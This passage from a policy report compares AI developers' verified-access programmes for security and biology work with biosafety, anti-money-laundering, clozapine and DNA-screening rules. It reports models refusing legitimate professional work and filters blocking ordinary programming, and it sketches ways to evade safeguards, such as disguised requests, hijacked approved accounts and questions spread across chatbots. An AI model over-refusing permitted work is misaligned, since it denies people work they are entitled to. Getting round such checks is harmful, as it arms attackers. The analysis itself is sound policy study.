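OpenAI wrote the requests itself and didn't publish how many there were. A reasonable safeguard might also refuse them. One asks for a macOS program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A tester might need this to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use the same program, and the request doesn't mention permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, and the other models refused.

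GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench in the standard setting, so the 2.0 percent figure doesn't mean that Sol refuses nearly all exploit work for verified defenders. Whether the model complies seems to depend heavily on how someone presents the task.

The evidence on more ordinary professional work comes mainly from Anthropic's comparison of blocks on defensive traffic and the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues. None of these tests followed professionals through their actual work, so they don't measure how many hours or projects professionals lost to refusals.

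### From application to withdrawal

Applicants to Anthropic's security programme first prove who they are. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their work, attest that they have certain security measures in place, and accept the terms. They must also let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption.

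Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is an approval email sent to one applicant in early September, when the programme had a single level. Anthropic stopped blocking basic penetration testing and bug-bounty work by default, but only for the uses the applicant had described. It continued to block ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. It warned that it would keep monitoring the account and could narrow or revoke the approval, and it gave the applicant a form for reporting wrongful blocks.

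In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. In every tier, Anthropic bars activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

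PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber opened in February 2026 with an automated identity check, and that OpenAI later added tiers for users willing to verify more about themselves. OpenAI initially hoped that very few users would need to join.

By August the programme was called Daybreak and had two main tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced vulnerability research and attack testing. OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their accounts with a physical security key. It approves access to Red separately.

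GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires further approval. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of customers because of what it could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This should help when the model would otherwise exceed the scope by accident, but it is less useful if the researcher lies about the scope.

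Anthropic had begun with an even smaller group, the members of Project Glasswing, which it set up to protect critical software. It gave them Claude Mythos Preview in April and let them upgrade to Mythos 5 in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the original membership at about 50, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. The 150 organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

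The table compares the programmes.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What the company loosens | What remains | US government's role | Numbers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified adults and organisations doing defensive work | Automated cyber blocks on models such as GPT-6 Sol | The model's own refusals, and standard safeguards on Astra | None stated | None stated |
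| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Separately approved users doing advanced research or attack testing | Many of the model's own refusals too, through GPT-5.6-Cyber | Usage rules and some blocks on high-risk or ambiguous requests | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with a further approval | Access to a stronger model trained for security work | As for Red, plus access only from approved internet addresses | Talks about an earlier Cyber model | "Small number" at launch; about 30 partners for an earlier model |
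| Anthropic, Project Glasswing with Mythos 5 | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers | Cyber safeguards | Safeguards in other fields | Works with Anthropic on expansion | About 50, then about 150 more |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | Blocks on defensive work and checking flaws | Blocks on offensive work | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with evidence of offensive testing work | Blocks on authorised attacks and exploits | Blocks on the highest-risk work | None stated | Up to 75 users each; total not stated |
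| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Blocks on the most severe techniques | Activities barred in every tier | Helps review every application | Up to 25 users each; total not stated |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Some biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Not specified | None stated | None stated |

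The earlier OpenAI model with about 30 partners was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which CyberMaterial reported on in June. Neither company says in its help pages how many applicants it has turned down.

Anthropic includes Mythos models in every security tier and varies the safeguards by tier. OpenAI keeps Astra's standard safeguards for Blue users, who must either accept the resulting refusals or switch to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. Switching to one of these weaker models for security work has much the same effect as a fallback.

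In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of biologists access to Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. It now describes the Life Sciences Verification Program as offering "a refined set of safeguards" that is more permissive for biology. This suggests verified biologists will still have some requests blocked, but the description is too brief to show whether a virologist could use the model for a whole project.

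### A two-person firm applies

Suppose two security researchers who run a small firm in Lisbon find a flaw in a widely used open-source program. They want an AI model to help them judge how serious it is before they report it. If they ask Fable 5.1 for an exploit without being verified, a weaker model answers.

Anthropic's Defense Access should be enough to confirm that the flaw is real. The firm can apply on an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Research that the firm does on its own initiative counts as internal use, which every tier covers.

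The firm needs Red Team Access to build a full exploit, and that requires an Enterprise or API account. It can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. The firm might eventually earn a credit for this flaw, but probably only after it has done the work it needs the model for.

Without such a credential, the firm must be at least a year old, have public information about its testing services, and provide a recent test report, contract or client reference. It also needs at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, which in a two-person firm means both people. They must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but in early December it warned that reviews were taking longer. While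 it waits, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

If the flaw is in a client's system, the firm needs another approval after it joins, which takes about a week. It would then wait around nine days for permission to check the flaw under Defense Access, or at least three weeks for permission to build an exploit under Red Team Access. A criminal who has found the same flaw doesn't have to wait. But once Anthropic has approved the firm's testing service, later jobs of the same kind shouldn't need a new application.

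A firm's location can matter as much as its skill. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an organisation's legal environment, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, among the reasons for refusing it. Anthropic was also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A Portuguese firm with commercial clients would probably have little trouble, but an equally competent firm in another country might be refused because of a legal environment it can't change.

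The firm first has to check that OpenAI's Daybreak is available in its region. If it is, the two researchers could each apply for Blue as individuals. They could then use GPT-6 Sol to confirm the flaw, but it might still refuse their exploit requests. They would need Red to use GPT-5.6-Cyber and a third approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also requires that users own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them. A copy of the program on the firm's own computer should meet that condition.

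Verification would probably help this firm confirm the flaw within days. Whether the firm could get help with a full exploit would depend largely on its certificates and past clients, which are imperfect evidence of its honesty.

### What a good check can do

When a penetration tester and a criminal send identical requests, information about the sender can sometimes distinguish them. Suppose 9,900 professionals and 100 attackers ask for exploits, and the developer approves 60 percent of the professionals and 2 percent of the attackers. That gives access to 5,940 professionals and two attackers, so attackers make up about 0.03 percent of the approved group, compared with 1 percent of everyone who asked.

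At the cut-off of about 0.1 percent calculated earlier, the developer should refuse an unknown user and help an approved one. In this example, verification gives nearly 6,000 professionals an answer they couldn't safely get otherwise.

Identity verification works only if it keeps out nearly all the attackers. If it lets in more than about six of the 100, the developer should refuse the approved group too. If approved users get a model that could do ten times as much damage, the cut-off falls to about 0.01 percent and even two attackers are too many, which is a good reason to demand more evidence for higher tiers. Monitoring can partly compensate for weaker verification by limiting the damage an impostor does before the developer notices.

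Verification can also make things worse for the people left out. The 3,960 professionals without approval now share their group with 98 of the 100 attackers, so attackers make up 2.4 percent of the group instead of 1 percent. This gives the developer more reason to suspect everyone in it, including honest people who never applied because they lacked a certificate or didn't want to send a passport scan. The easier it is for professionals to join the programme, the stronger this effect becomes, because fewer of them remain in the unapproved group.

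### How someone could deceive the check

A passport check shows who someone is, but little about what they intend to do. A qualified tester can later misuse their access, and a criminal can take over an approved account. Much of what organisations tell Anthropic about their own security is also self-attested, so a dishonest applicant can make it up.

The companies try to make deception harder to carry out and easier to trace. OpenAI requires physical security keys so that a thief can't log in with a stolen password alone. Anthropic limits the number of people who can use its higher tiers, and both companies monitor what approved users do. An attacker who has provided real identity documents also risks prosecution. These measures should deter many criminals, although a government's hackers could probably set up a convincing front company.

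Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical problem in its checks. It apologised for the error and invited them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Its help page doesn't explain the problem, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had approved people it shouldn't have or had checked legitimate users incorrectly. Either way, people who relied on the access for their work lost it through no fault of their own.

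### Large organisations and small ones

Anthropic's first partners were mostly organisations that it already knew or that ran important infrastructure. A freelance researcher may have a good reputation but is less likely than a large bank to have an annual report, managed devices and a legal department. OpenAI's application form for organisations seeking access for whole teams includes a section on the applicant's relationship with OpenAI. This may help OpenAI confirm who the applicant is, but it could also favour existing customers.

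The best argument for starting with large organisations is that many other people depend on their software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small business benefits without having to apply for access. Anthropic also accepts individuals for Defense Access and has a separate route for small testing firms, so it hasn't limited its programme to well-known organisations. OpenAI lists "democratizing cyber defense" first among the five parts of its cybersecurity plan, but so far it has started by releasing its strongest security models to small groups.

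A company can also share a model's results without giving people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the user only a finished result, such as a patch. Because users can't instruct the model, they can't ask it for an exploit. In August Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

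This could help a hospital with no security specialists more than verified access would. It helps the firm in Lisbon much less, because the firm needs to test its own ideas. Independent researchers find many serious flaws this way, so delaying them may leave some flaws unfixed for longer.

### Privacy and the power to refuse

Verified access means giving personal data to a technology company and sometimes to its contractors. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID and runs know-your-customer checks like those banks use. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, for its identity checks. A database that links pseudonyms to passports is a serious risk for security researchers who hide their names because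 of threats from criminals or a government.

Both companies can reply that verification is optional and that most programming work doesn't require it. This is a reasonable answer for someone who is only occasionally blocked. It is weaker for a professional whose competitors all have the stronger model, because refusing verification could mean losing clients. The companies could reduce the privacy risk by deleting identity documents soon after the check and keeping only a record that the person passed.

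Verification also lets private companies decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. For Anthropic's highest tier, the US government also takes part in the review, so people who test a power grid in another country may need US government approval.

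The companies have some good reasons for keeping this power. They may have to answer for an attack carried out with their models, and they need to be able to cut off a suspicious account quickly. Explaining exactly why an applicant failed could also teach impostors how to pass. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days and keep ordinary access in the meantime. But the same company reviews the second application, so reapplying is a poor substitute for an independent appeal.

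The companies could keep their process fast and secret and still publish how many people apply, how many they approve and how many later lose access, broken down by country and size of organisation. An impostor would learn almost nothing from these figures about how to pass, but the public could see whether firms like the one in Lisbon usually get in.

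## What do other fields that match precautions to hazards show?

Laboratories, banks, drug regulators and DNA makers have matched precautions to hazards for years, and they have had many of the problems that AI users complain about. Banks report far more suspicious activity than investigators follow up. An American drug-safety programme, which the regulator ended in 2025, interrupted treatment for severely ill patients. DNA makers can keep false alarms rare, partly because they can compare each order with known dangerous sequences.

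| Field | What is graded | Who decides | Harmless cases caught | Who pays | How rules are loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biosafety | The organism, the procedure and the staff's skill | Mostly the laboratory's own institution | No refusals, but everyone doing the work takes the precautions | The laboratory | A new local risk assessment |
| Money-laundering checks | Customers and their transactions | The bank, under government rules | Unknown, but authorities follow up few reports | Banks, and customers who lose accounts | Government guidance |
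| Clozapine, a restricted drug | The drug | The federal regulator | Every patient had to enrol | Patients, prescribers and pharmacies | A regulator's review |
| DNA synthesis | The sequence, then the customer | The DNA maker, increasingly under government standards | About 1 order in 5,000 in one test | DNA makers and some customers | Exemptions for harmless sequences and approved laboratories |

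### Attention in proportion to risk

The general theory behind these systems is risk-based regulation. A regulator estimates how likely each firm or activity is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then concentrates on the highest risks. An inspectorate with 50 staff and 10,000 firms has to choose which firms to inspect, and this method spares most harmless firms a visit. Capability thresholds apply similar reasoning to AI models.

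A known weakness of risk-based regulation is that it can overlook small risks that add up to a large one. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, observe that regulators tend to start with high risks, although low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what they regulate. Suppose one large firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 million, while each of 10,000 small firms has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100,000 of damage, an expected loss of $1,000. The small firms' expected losses total $10 million, but a regulator that ranks firms one by one may never reach them.

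The estimates can also be badly wrong. Before the 2007 run on the British bank Northern Rock, the Financial Services Authority had allowed three years between full risk assessments of the bank, the longest interval it used. Black and Baldwin argued in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (2010) that, besides risk scores, regulators have to respond to firms' behaviour and culture, the institutions around the regulator, how different controls interact, the regulator's own performance, and change.

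How controls interact is a familiar problem in AI. For example, when OpenAI removed its automated filters for verified defenders, the change made little difference in its test because the model itself kept refusing.

A risk score also depends on the regulator's goals. A regulator responsible for access to a useful product as well as for preventing attacks has to count a virologist's unanswered question as a harm, while one concerned only with preventing attacks does not.

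### Biosafety levels

Biological laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for well-understood microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill, and level 4 is for organisms such as the Ebola virus. Higher levels require stricter working practices, more protective equipment and more secure buildings. AI Safety Levels are named after this system.

A biosafety level describes a laboratory, and a separate scale of risk groups describes the organism. According to Lab Manager, a risk group has no operational consequences by itself and is only an input to a risk assessment. The two numbers usually match, but a laboratory may need a higher level if the planned procedure is unusually hazardous.

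Training material from New York State's Wadsworth Center sets out the assessment in steps. Staff choose an initial level based on the organism's hazards, consider the procedure's hazards, and then settle the final level and any extra precautions. They also check staff skills and the condition of the safety equipment, and go over the plan with knowledgeable people. According to Tradeline, the current US manual places this review before the research begins.

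The procedure matters because people can become infected by inhaling tiny droplets that drift through the room and stay in the lungs. An older edition of the manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, calls a procedure's potential to release microbes into the air the most important operational reason for containment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US laboratories could therefore run routine diagnostic tests on patient samples at level 2, but needed level 3 to grow the virus.

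Most of these decisions are local. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory and says that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. One of its editors told a National Academies workshop that other countries have used it as a basis for regulation. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires level 4 for all work with organisms in the highest risk group. For work with recombinant DNA, an institutional committee reviews the assessment, and NIH rules require the committee to include at least two members from outside the institution.

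A biosafety level doesn't stop anyone from doing an experiment, so it has no false-positive rate to compare with an AI classifier's. Its precautions slow the work and require expensive rooms, for careful scientists as much as for careless ones. If scientists switch to a less hazardous procedure, a new assessment can reduce the precautions even though the organism is the same.

A capability finding resembles a risk group, since it describes the model rather than what someone is doing with it. Screening requests with a classifier adds something like an assessment of the procedure, but the classifier has very little information about the laboratory. A virologist's institution may have approved her experiment, inspected her equipment and trained her staff, while the classifier has only the text of the conversation.

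### Bank monitoring

US law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering, the disguising of criminal income as legitimate money. Monitoring software flags unusual transactions, and bank employees then clear each alert or file a suspicious activity report with the government. Banks also rate their customers by risk, so a shop that deposits large amounts of cash usually gets more scrutiny than someone with a salary.

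The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received about 4.6 million in its 2023 financial year. Nobody knows how many of them were about innocent people. In *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), the European police agency Europol found that authorities further investigated only about 10 percent of the reports they received, a share that had not changed since 2006.

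Some of the remaining 90 percent may still have been useful. Investigators may have been short of time, and a report that leads nowhere today may help in a later case. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2020 that more than 72 percent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That estimate covers the use of routine reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious transactions.

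Banks have a strong incentive to report too many transactions. A bank that misses a money launderer may pay an enormous fine, but an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. In the earlier formula for a cut-off, the bank behaves as though *c*, the cost of a false alarm, were close to zero. In the economist Előd Takáts's model (*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, 2011), when fines are too high, banks report transactions that are less and less suspicious, and the reports become less informative.

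For example, suppose investigators can read 100 reports a week and can't tell which are important before reading them. If banks file 100 reports that week and 20 concern real launderers, the investigators see all 20. If nervous banks file 1,000 reports and 25 concern real launderers, the investigators see only two or three. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks bear some of the cost of over-reporting.

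AI developers face a similar imbalance, because the laws on catastrophic risk penalise some safety failures but set no limit on wrongful refusals. But they face more pressure from customers than banks do. A bank can usually report a payment and still let it go through without the customer noticing, while someone who is refused an answer notices at once and may switch to a competitor. This pressure protects people who ask about cholesterol better than it protects virologists, who are too few to affect a large company's revenue much.

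Banks can also avoid the problem by refusing to serve certain kinds of customer, a practice called derisking. GAO (2018) surveyed banks near the US border with Mexico and estimated that 80 percent had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Nearly as many had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because serving them drew closer official oversight. A legitimate business that handles a lot of cash could therefore lose its account without having done anything suspicious. Anthropic made a comparable choice when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, although it narrowed the block within two months.

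A bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them. This keeps launderers from learning that they are under suspicion, but an innocent person whose account is closed may never find out why. Compliance also costs small banks proportionally more. It accounted for about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks in GAO's 2020 review, compared with less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

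In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking agencies clarified that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This small change corrects a bad incentive, because an employee who has to write a careful justification for clearing an innocent customer may find it easier to file a report.

### The end of the clozapine programme

Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia that other medicines haven't helped. According to The Medical Letter, doctors generally consider it the most effective drug for the illness, and it reduces suicide risk more than other antipsychotics do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Regular blood tests can detect the shortage early enough to treat it.

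The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved clozapine in 1989. At first, each manufacturer kept its own patient registry (Pharmacy Times, 2025). In 2015 the FDA set up a single Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of special safety requirements for a drug. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and prescribers had to submit blood test results. Pharmacists had to check a patient's enrolment and results before dispensing the drug.

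These checks applied to everyone, including patients who had taken clozapine safely for years, although most of the danger comes in the first 18 weeks. A missing form could keep a healthy patient from getting the drug. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that the programme sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions in treatment. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Officially Removes REMS Requirement for Clozapine* describes long-standing complaints about delays and their effects on families.

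To decide whether the programme was still necessary, the FDA examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether health workers now understood it better, and how closely they monitored patients. It worked with a hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own monitoring network, and the studies together covered 20 years of data. In November 2024, two advisory committees met jointly to discuss the findings and heard public testimony from patients and carers. The members generally agreed that blood tests should continue but that the reporting and training requirements were no longer needed.

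The FDA stopped expecting people to participate in February 2025, according to ASCP, and formally removed the programme on 13 June. The drug had not become safer, but prescribers understood its risk of severe neutropenia much better than in 1989, according to the FDA (2025), which noted that the risk never reaches zero. The agency kept its strongest warning on the label and still recommends regular blood tests. A missing result no longer automatically stops the pharmacist from dispensing the drug, so the doctor can weigh a late test against the danger of interrupting treatment.

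The clozapine decision is the clearest of the four examples of a regulator deciding that a safeguard blocked too much. The FDA could separate the precaution from its enforcement, so it kept the blood test and dropped the requirement to prove that the test had taken place. It also had an easier comparison to make than an AI developer does, because the same patient faces the drug's side effects and the consequences of going without it. When a developer answers a dangerous virology question, the scientist gets the benefit and strangers bear most of the risk. The decision is therefore a good example of how to review a safeguard, but not a guide to how much risk a developer should accept.

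### DNA synthesis screening

Biologists often order custom DNA online. Companies make the sequence and mail the DNA, or sell benchtop machines that make it in the customer's laboratory. Someone could use either option to build a dangerous virus, so most large companies screen both the sequence and the buyer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen voluntarily and handle an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis.

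For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) collected responses from 18 companies and other organisations in the field. Typically, the maker confirms the customer's identity and link to a trusted institution, while software compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. If the closest match is one of these sequences, a person reviews the order and contacts the customer. The maker may ask for an export licence, or for evidence that the customer has a legitimate use and suitable biosafety arrangements. It then fills or cancels the order.

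Reviewing flagged orders is a large part of the cost of screening. Diggans and Leproust, of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, wrote in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that interpreting the matches generally took someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) contrasts fairly cheap screening tools with the skilled labour that human review requires. Seven of the organisations Kane and Parker interviewed passed on at least part of the cost of screening or export paperwork to customers.

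### How rare false alarms can be

SecureDNA, a free automated system, was designed to avoid most of this human review. Its database consists of short stretches of DNA and protein, and it flags an order only if part of the order matches one exactly. If *β* is the set of stretches from controlled organisms, *β′* a set of altered versions that would probably still work, and *α* the set of stretches also found in harmless sequences, the system looks for

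(*β* ∪ *β′*) − *α*

It searches for dangerous sequences and their likely disguises, excluding any that also occur in ordinary biology. Anthropic similarly reduced false alarms by adding detailed descriptions of harmless uses to its classifiers' instructions.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the SecureDNA screening system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. Of these, 96 percent had no match. The system would have recommended denying 0.27 percent unless the customer had authorisation. Thirty orders, or about 1 in 5,000, were false alarms. These came from relatives or mutants of controlled viruses that were missing from GenBank, the public sequence database the developers had used to identify stretches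 that also occur in harmless DNA. The sample may have contained unusually few hazardous sequences, because it included only DNA that companies had agreed to make.

About 93 percent of the recommended denials were therefore correct, meaning the order contained a controlled sequence, but the customers weren't necessarily dangerous. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests for controlled sequences worldwide each day, compared with about four false alarms. A vaccine researcher who needs DNA from the 1918 influenza virus would be correctly blocked but still unable to work. The same is true of a penetration tester whose request Anthropic meant to block.

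SecureDNA handles this with exemption tokens. The researcher asks a local biosafety officer to approve particular organisms or sequences, and the officer signs the request electronically. Members of the approved laboratory can then order those sequences, but only for delivery to the laboratory's registered address or for use on a benchtop machine. The officer already knows what work the laboratory is allowed to do, whereas AI companies that offer verified access usually have to judge a distant applicant from documents.

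DNA makers also keep their approvals narrow. None of the companies Kane and Parker interviewed gave any customer blanket approval to buy dangerous sequences. One skipped the follow-up when a customer reordered a sequence it had already cleared, but checked again if the customer wanted a different one. The US government considered a shared list of approved customers in 2010. It rejected the idea, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, because companies would have had to share their customer lists and update them too often.

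### Evasion and the new American rules

An attacker can split a dangerous DNA sequence into pieces and order them from different companies. In a test that Baum and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 DNA makers shipped fragments that together were enough to make the 1918 influenza virus. No company could see what the others were supplying. Someone could similarly spread a series of harmless-looking questions across several chatbots from different developers.

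Screening shorter pieces makes this harder, but short pieces are more likely to match harmless organisms by chance. Six of the consortium's members told Kane and Parker that they screened only sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), while others set minimums between 20 and 60 or screened everything. SecureDNA screens pieces as short as 30 nucleotides, using a method that reduces chance matches. Baum and colleagues still expect AI-designed proteins to make sequence screening gradually less effective, because a new protein could do the same job as a dangerous one without resembling it.

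On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy to replace a 2024 framework that relied mainly on DNA makers to vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

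The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems, partly by trying to get past them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years because of one researcher's violation. That gives universities a good reason to follow the rules, but it could also make them overcautious, as fines have made banks.

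The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or the benchtop machines already in use. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomed the policy but warned that attackers could still assemble a dangerous sequence from pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. NIST's work also depends on funding it may not get. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) had called in June for mandatory screening, and bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirements to the whole market. Hopkins (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

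### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI capabilities change much faster than the hazards in these fields. The FDA had 20 years of data on clozapine, whose chemistry had stayed the same. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a more capable model in less than three months, and open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones at hacking within months. By the time researchers finished a study as thorough as the FDA's, the model would be obsolete and attackers might have free access to something better. But a developer can retrain a classifier in weeks, while clozapine patients waited years for their rules to change. It is therefore unreasonable to require a long record of harm before each adjustment, but developers also have less excuse for leaving a bad filter in place.

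A general-purpose model is also much harder to supervise than a single product or experiment. A biosafety committee reads a plan before the work starts, and a pharmacist knows which drug is on the prescription, but an AI conversation can move from a cholesterol reading to a toxin within minutes, without anyone having described the project in advance. DNA screeners can compare a sequence letter by letter with a known virus, but a request in ordinary language can be worded in countless ways, so an AI classifier probably can't match SecureDNA's accuracy by copying its method.

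Biosafety levels and the clozapine programme mainly deal with accidents and side effects. Banks and DNA makers are better guides to the problem of jailbreaks, because money launderers and people seeking dangerous DNA change their behaviour in response to safeguards. But someone attacking a chatbot can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon, while someone ordering DNA has to pay, give a delivery address and wait for a parcel. AI developers therefore have a stronger case than DNA makers for a safety margin, and more reason to look for patterns across many requests.

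AI differs most from these other fields in who makes the decisions. Banks and DNA makers also judge individual cases themselves, but banks answer to government supervisors, and the new US policy will have NIST test the systems that screen DNA. An AI developer generally writes its own capability thresholds, tests its own models, decides which requests count as harmless and reports its own false-positive rate. Outside groups such as METR and UK AISI examine some of this work, but they can't order a developer to tighten or loosen a filter. Patients who couldn't get clozapine were able to describe the effects of the rules at a public hearing, to an agency with the power to change them, while a virologist who can't get an answer from Fable 5 can send feedback to Anthropic.

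## What other ways of setting safeguards are there?

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when a model may be dangerous. The threshold doesn't help the developer estimate how likely anyone is to do harm with the model, or how many harmless requests the safeguards may block. Other approaches are meant to fill these gaps, and most would work better alongside capability thresholds than instead of them.

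We can compare how these approaches affect refusals by looking at three users. A biology student wants to know how a virus enters a cell. A security defender wants an exploit to confirm a flaw in her employer's software. An attacker with money and technical training disguises requests as legitimate work.

### Limits on risk instead of capability

A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do a certain amount of economic damage. Some regulators already use such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's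 annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Risk also depends on how many attackers there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster without asking how likely that is, which can make their capability thresholds too strict. Users would then face refusals that prevent little harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that safeguards are harder to justify and adjust when developers don't tie them to specific ways that harm could happen.

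This is difficult because the estimates are so uncertain. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic. One expert thinks that 20 groups a year would try to cause one, and that the model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is about 1 in 500, so the safeguards have to remove 99.5 percent of it. Another expert thinks that two groups would try, and that the model would raise each one's chance by 1 in a million. The added risk is then 1 in 500,000, so the model meets the limit without safeguards. A company that wants to release the model has an incentive to choose the second expert's estimate.

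Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then test for those capabilities. This doesn't improve the risk estimates, but capability thresholds already depend on the same kind of guess, usually without anyone writing it down.

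Companies are still far from setting precise limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0 percent for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because OpenAI describes how severe a harm must be but attaches no probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for producing such numbers and applies them to AI-assisted hacking. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises starting with a few scenarios and defining limits precisely enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same result. But according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), there are still no widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

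Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing risk until the burden of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer under this rule could count wrongful refusals as part of that burden. The July classifier on Fable 5 might have failed this test, since it interrupted programmers to block something that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could do.

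### Counting only what a model adds

Marginal risk is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. Developers already use this idea when they measure uplift against the tools of 2021 or 2023. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* requires a risk to be "net new" before the company tracks it. Similarly, European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

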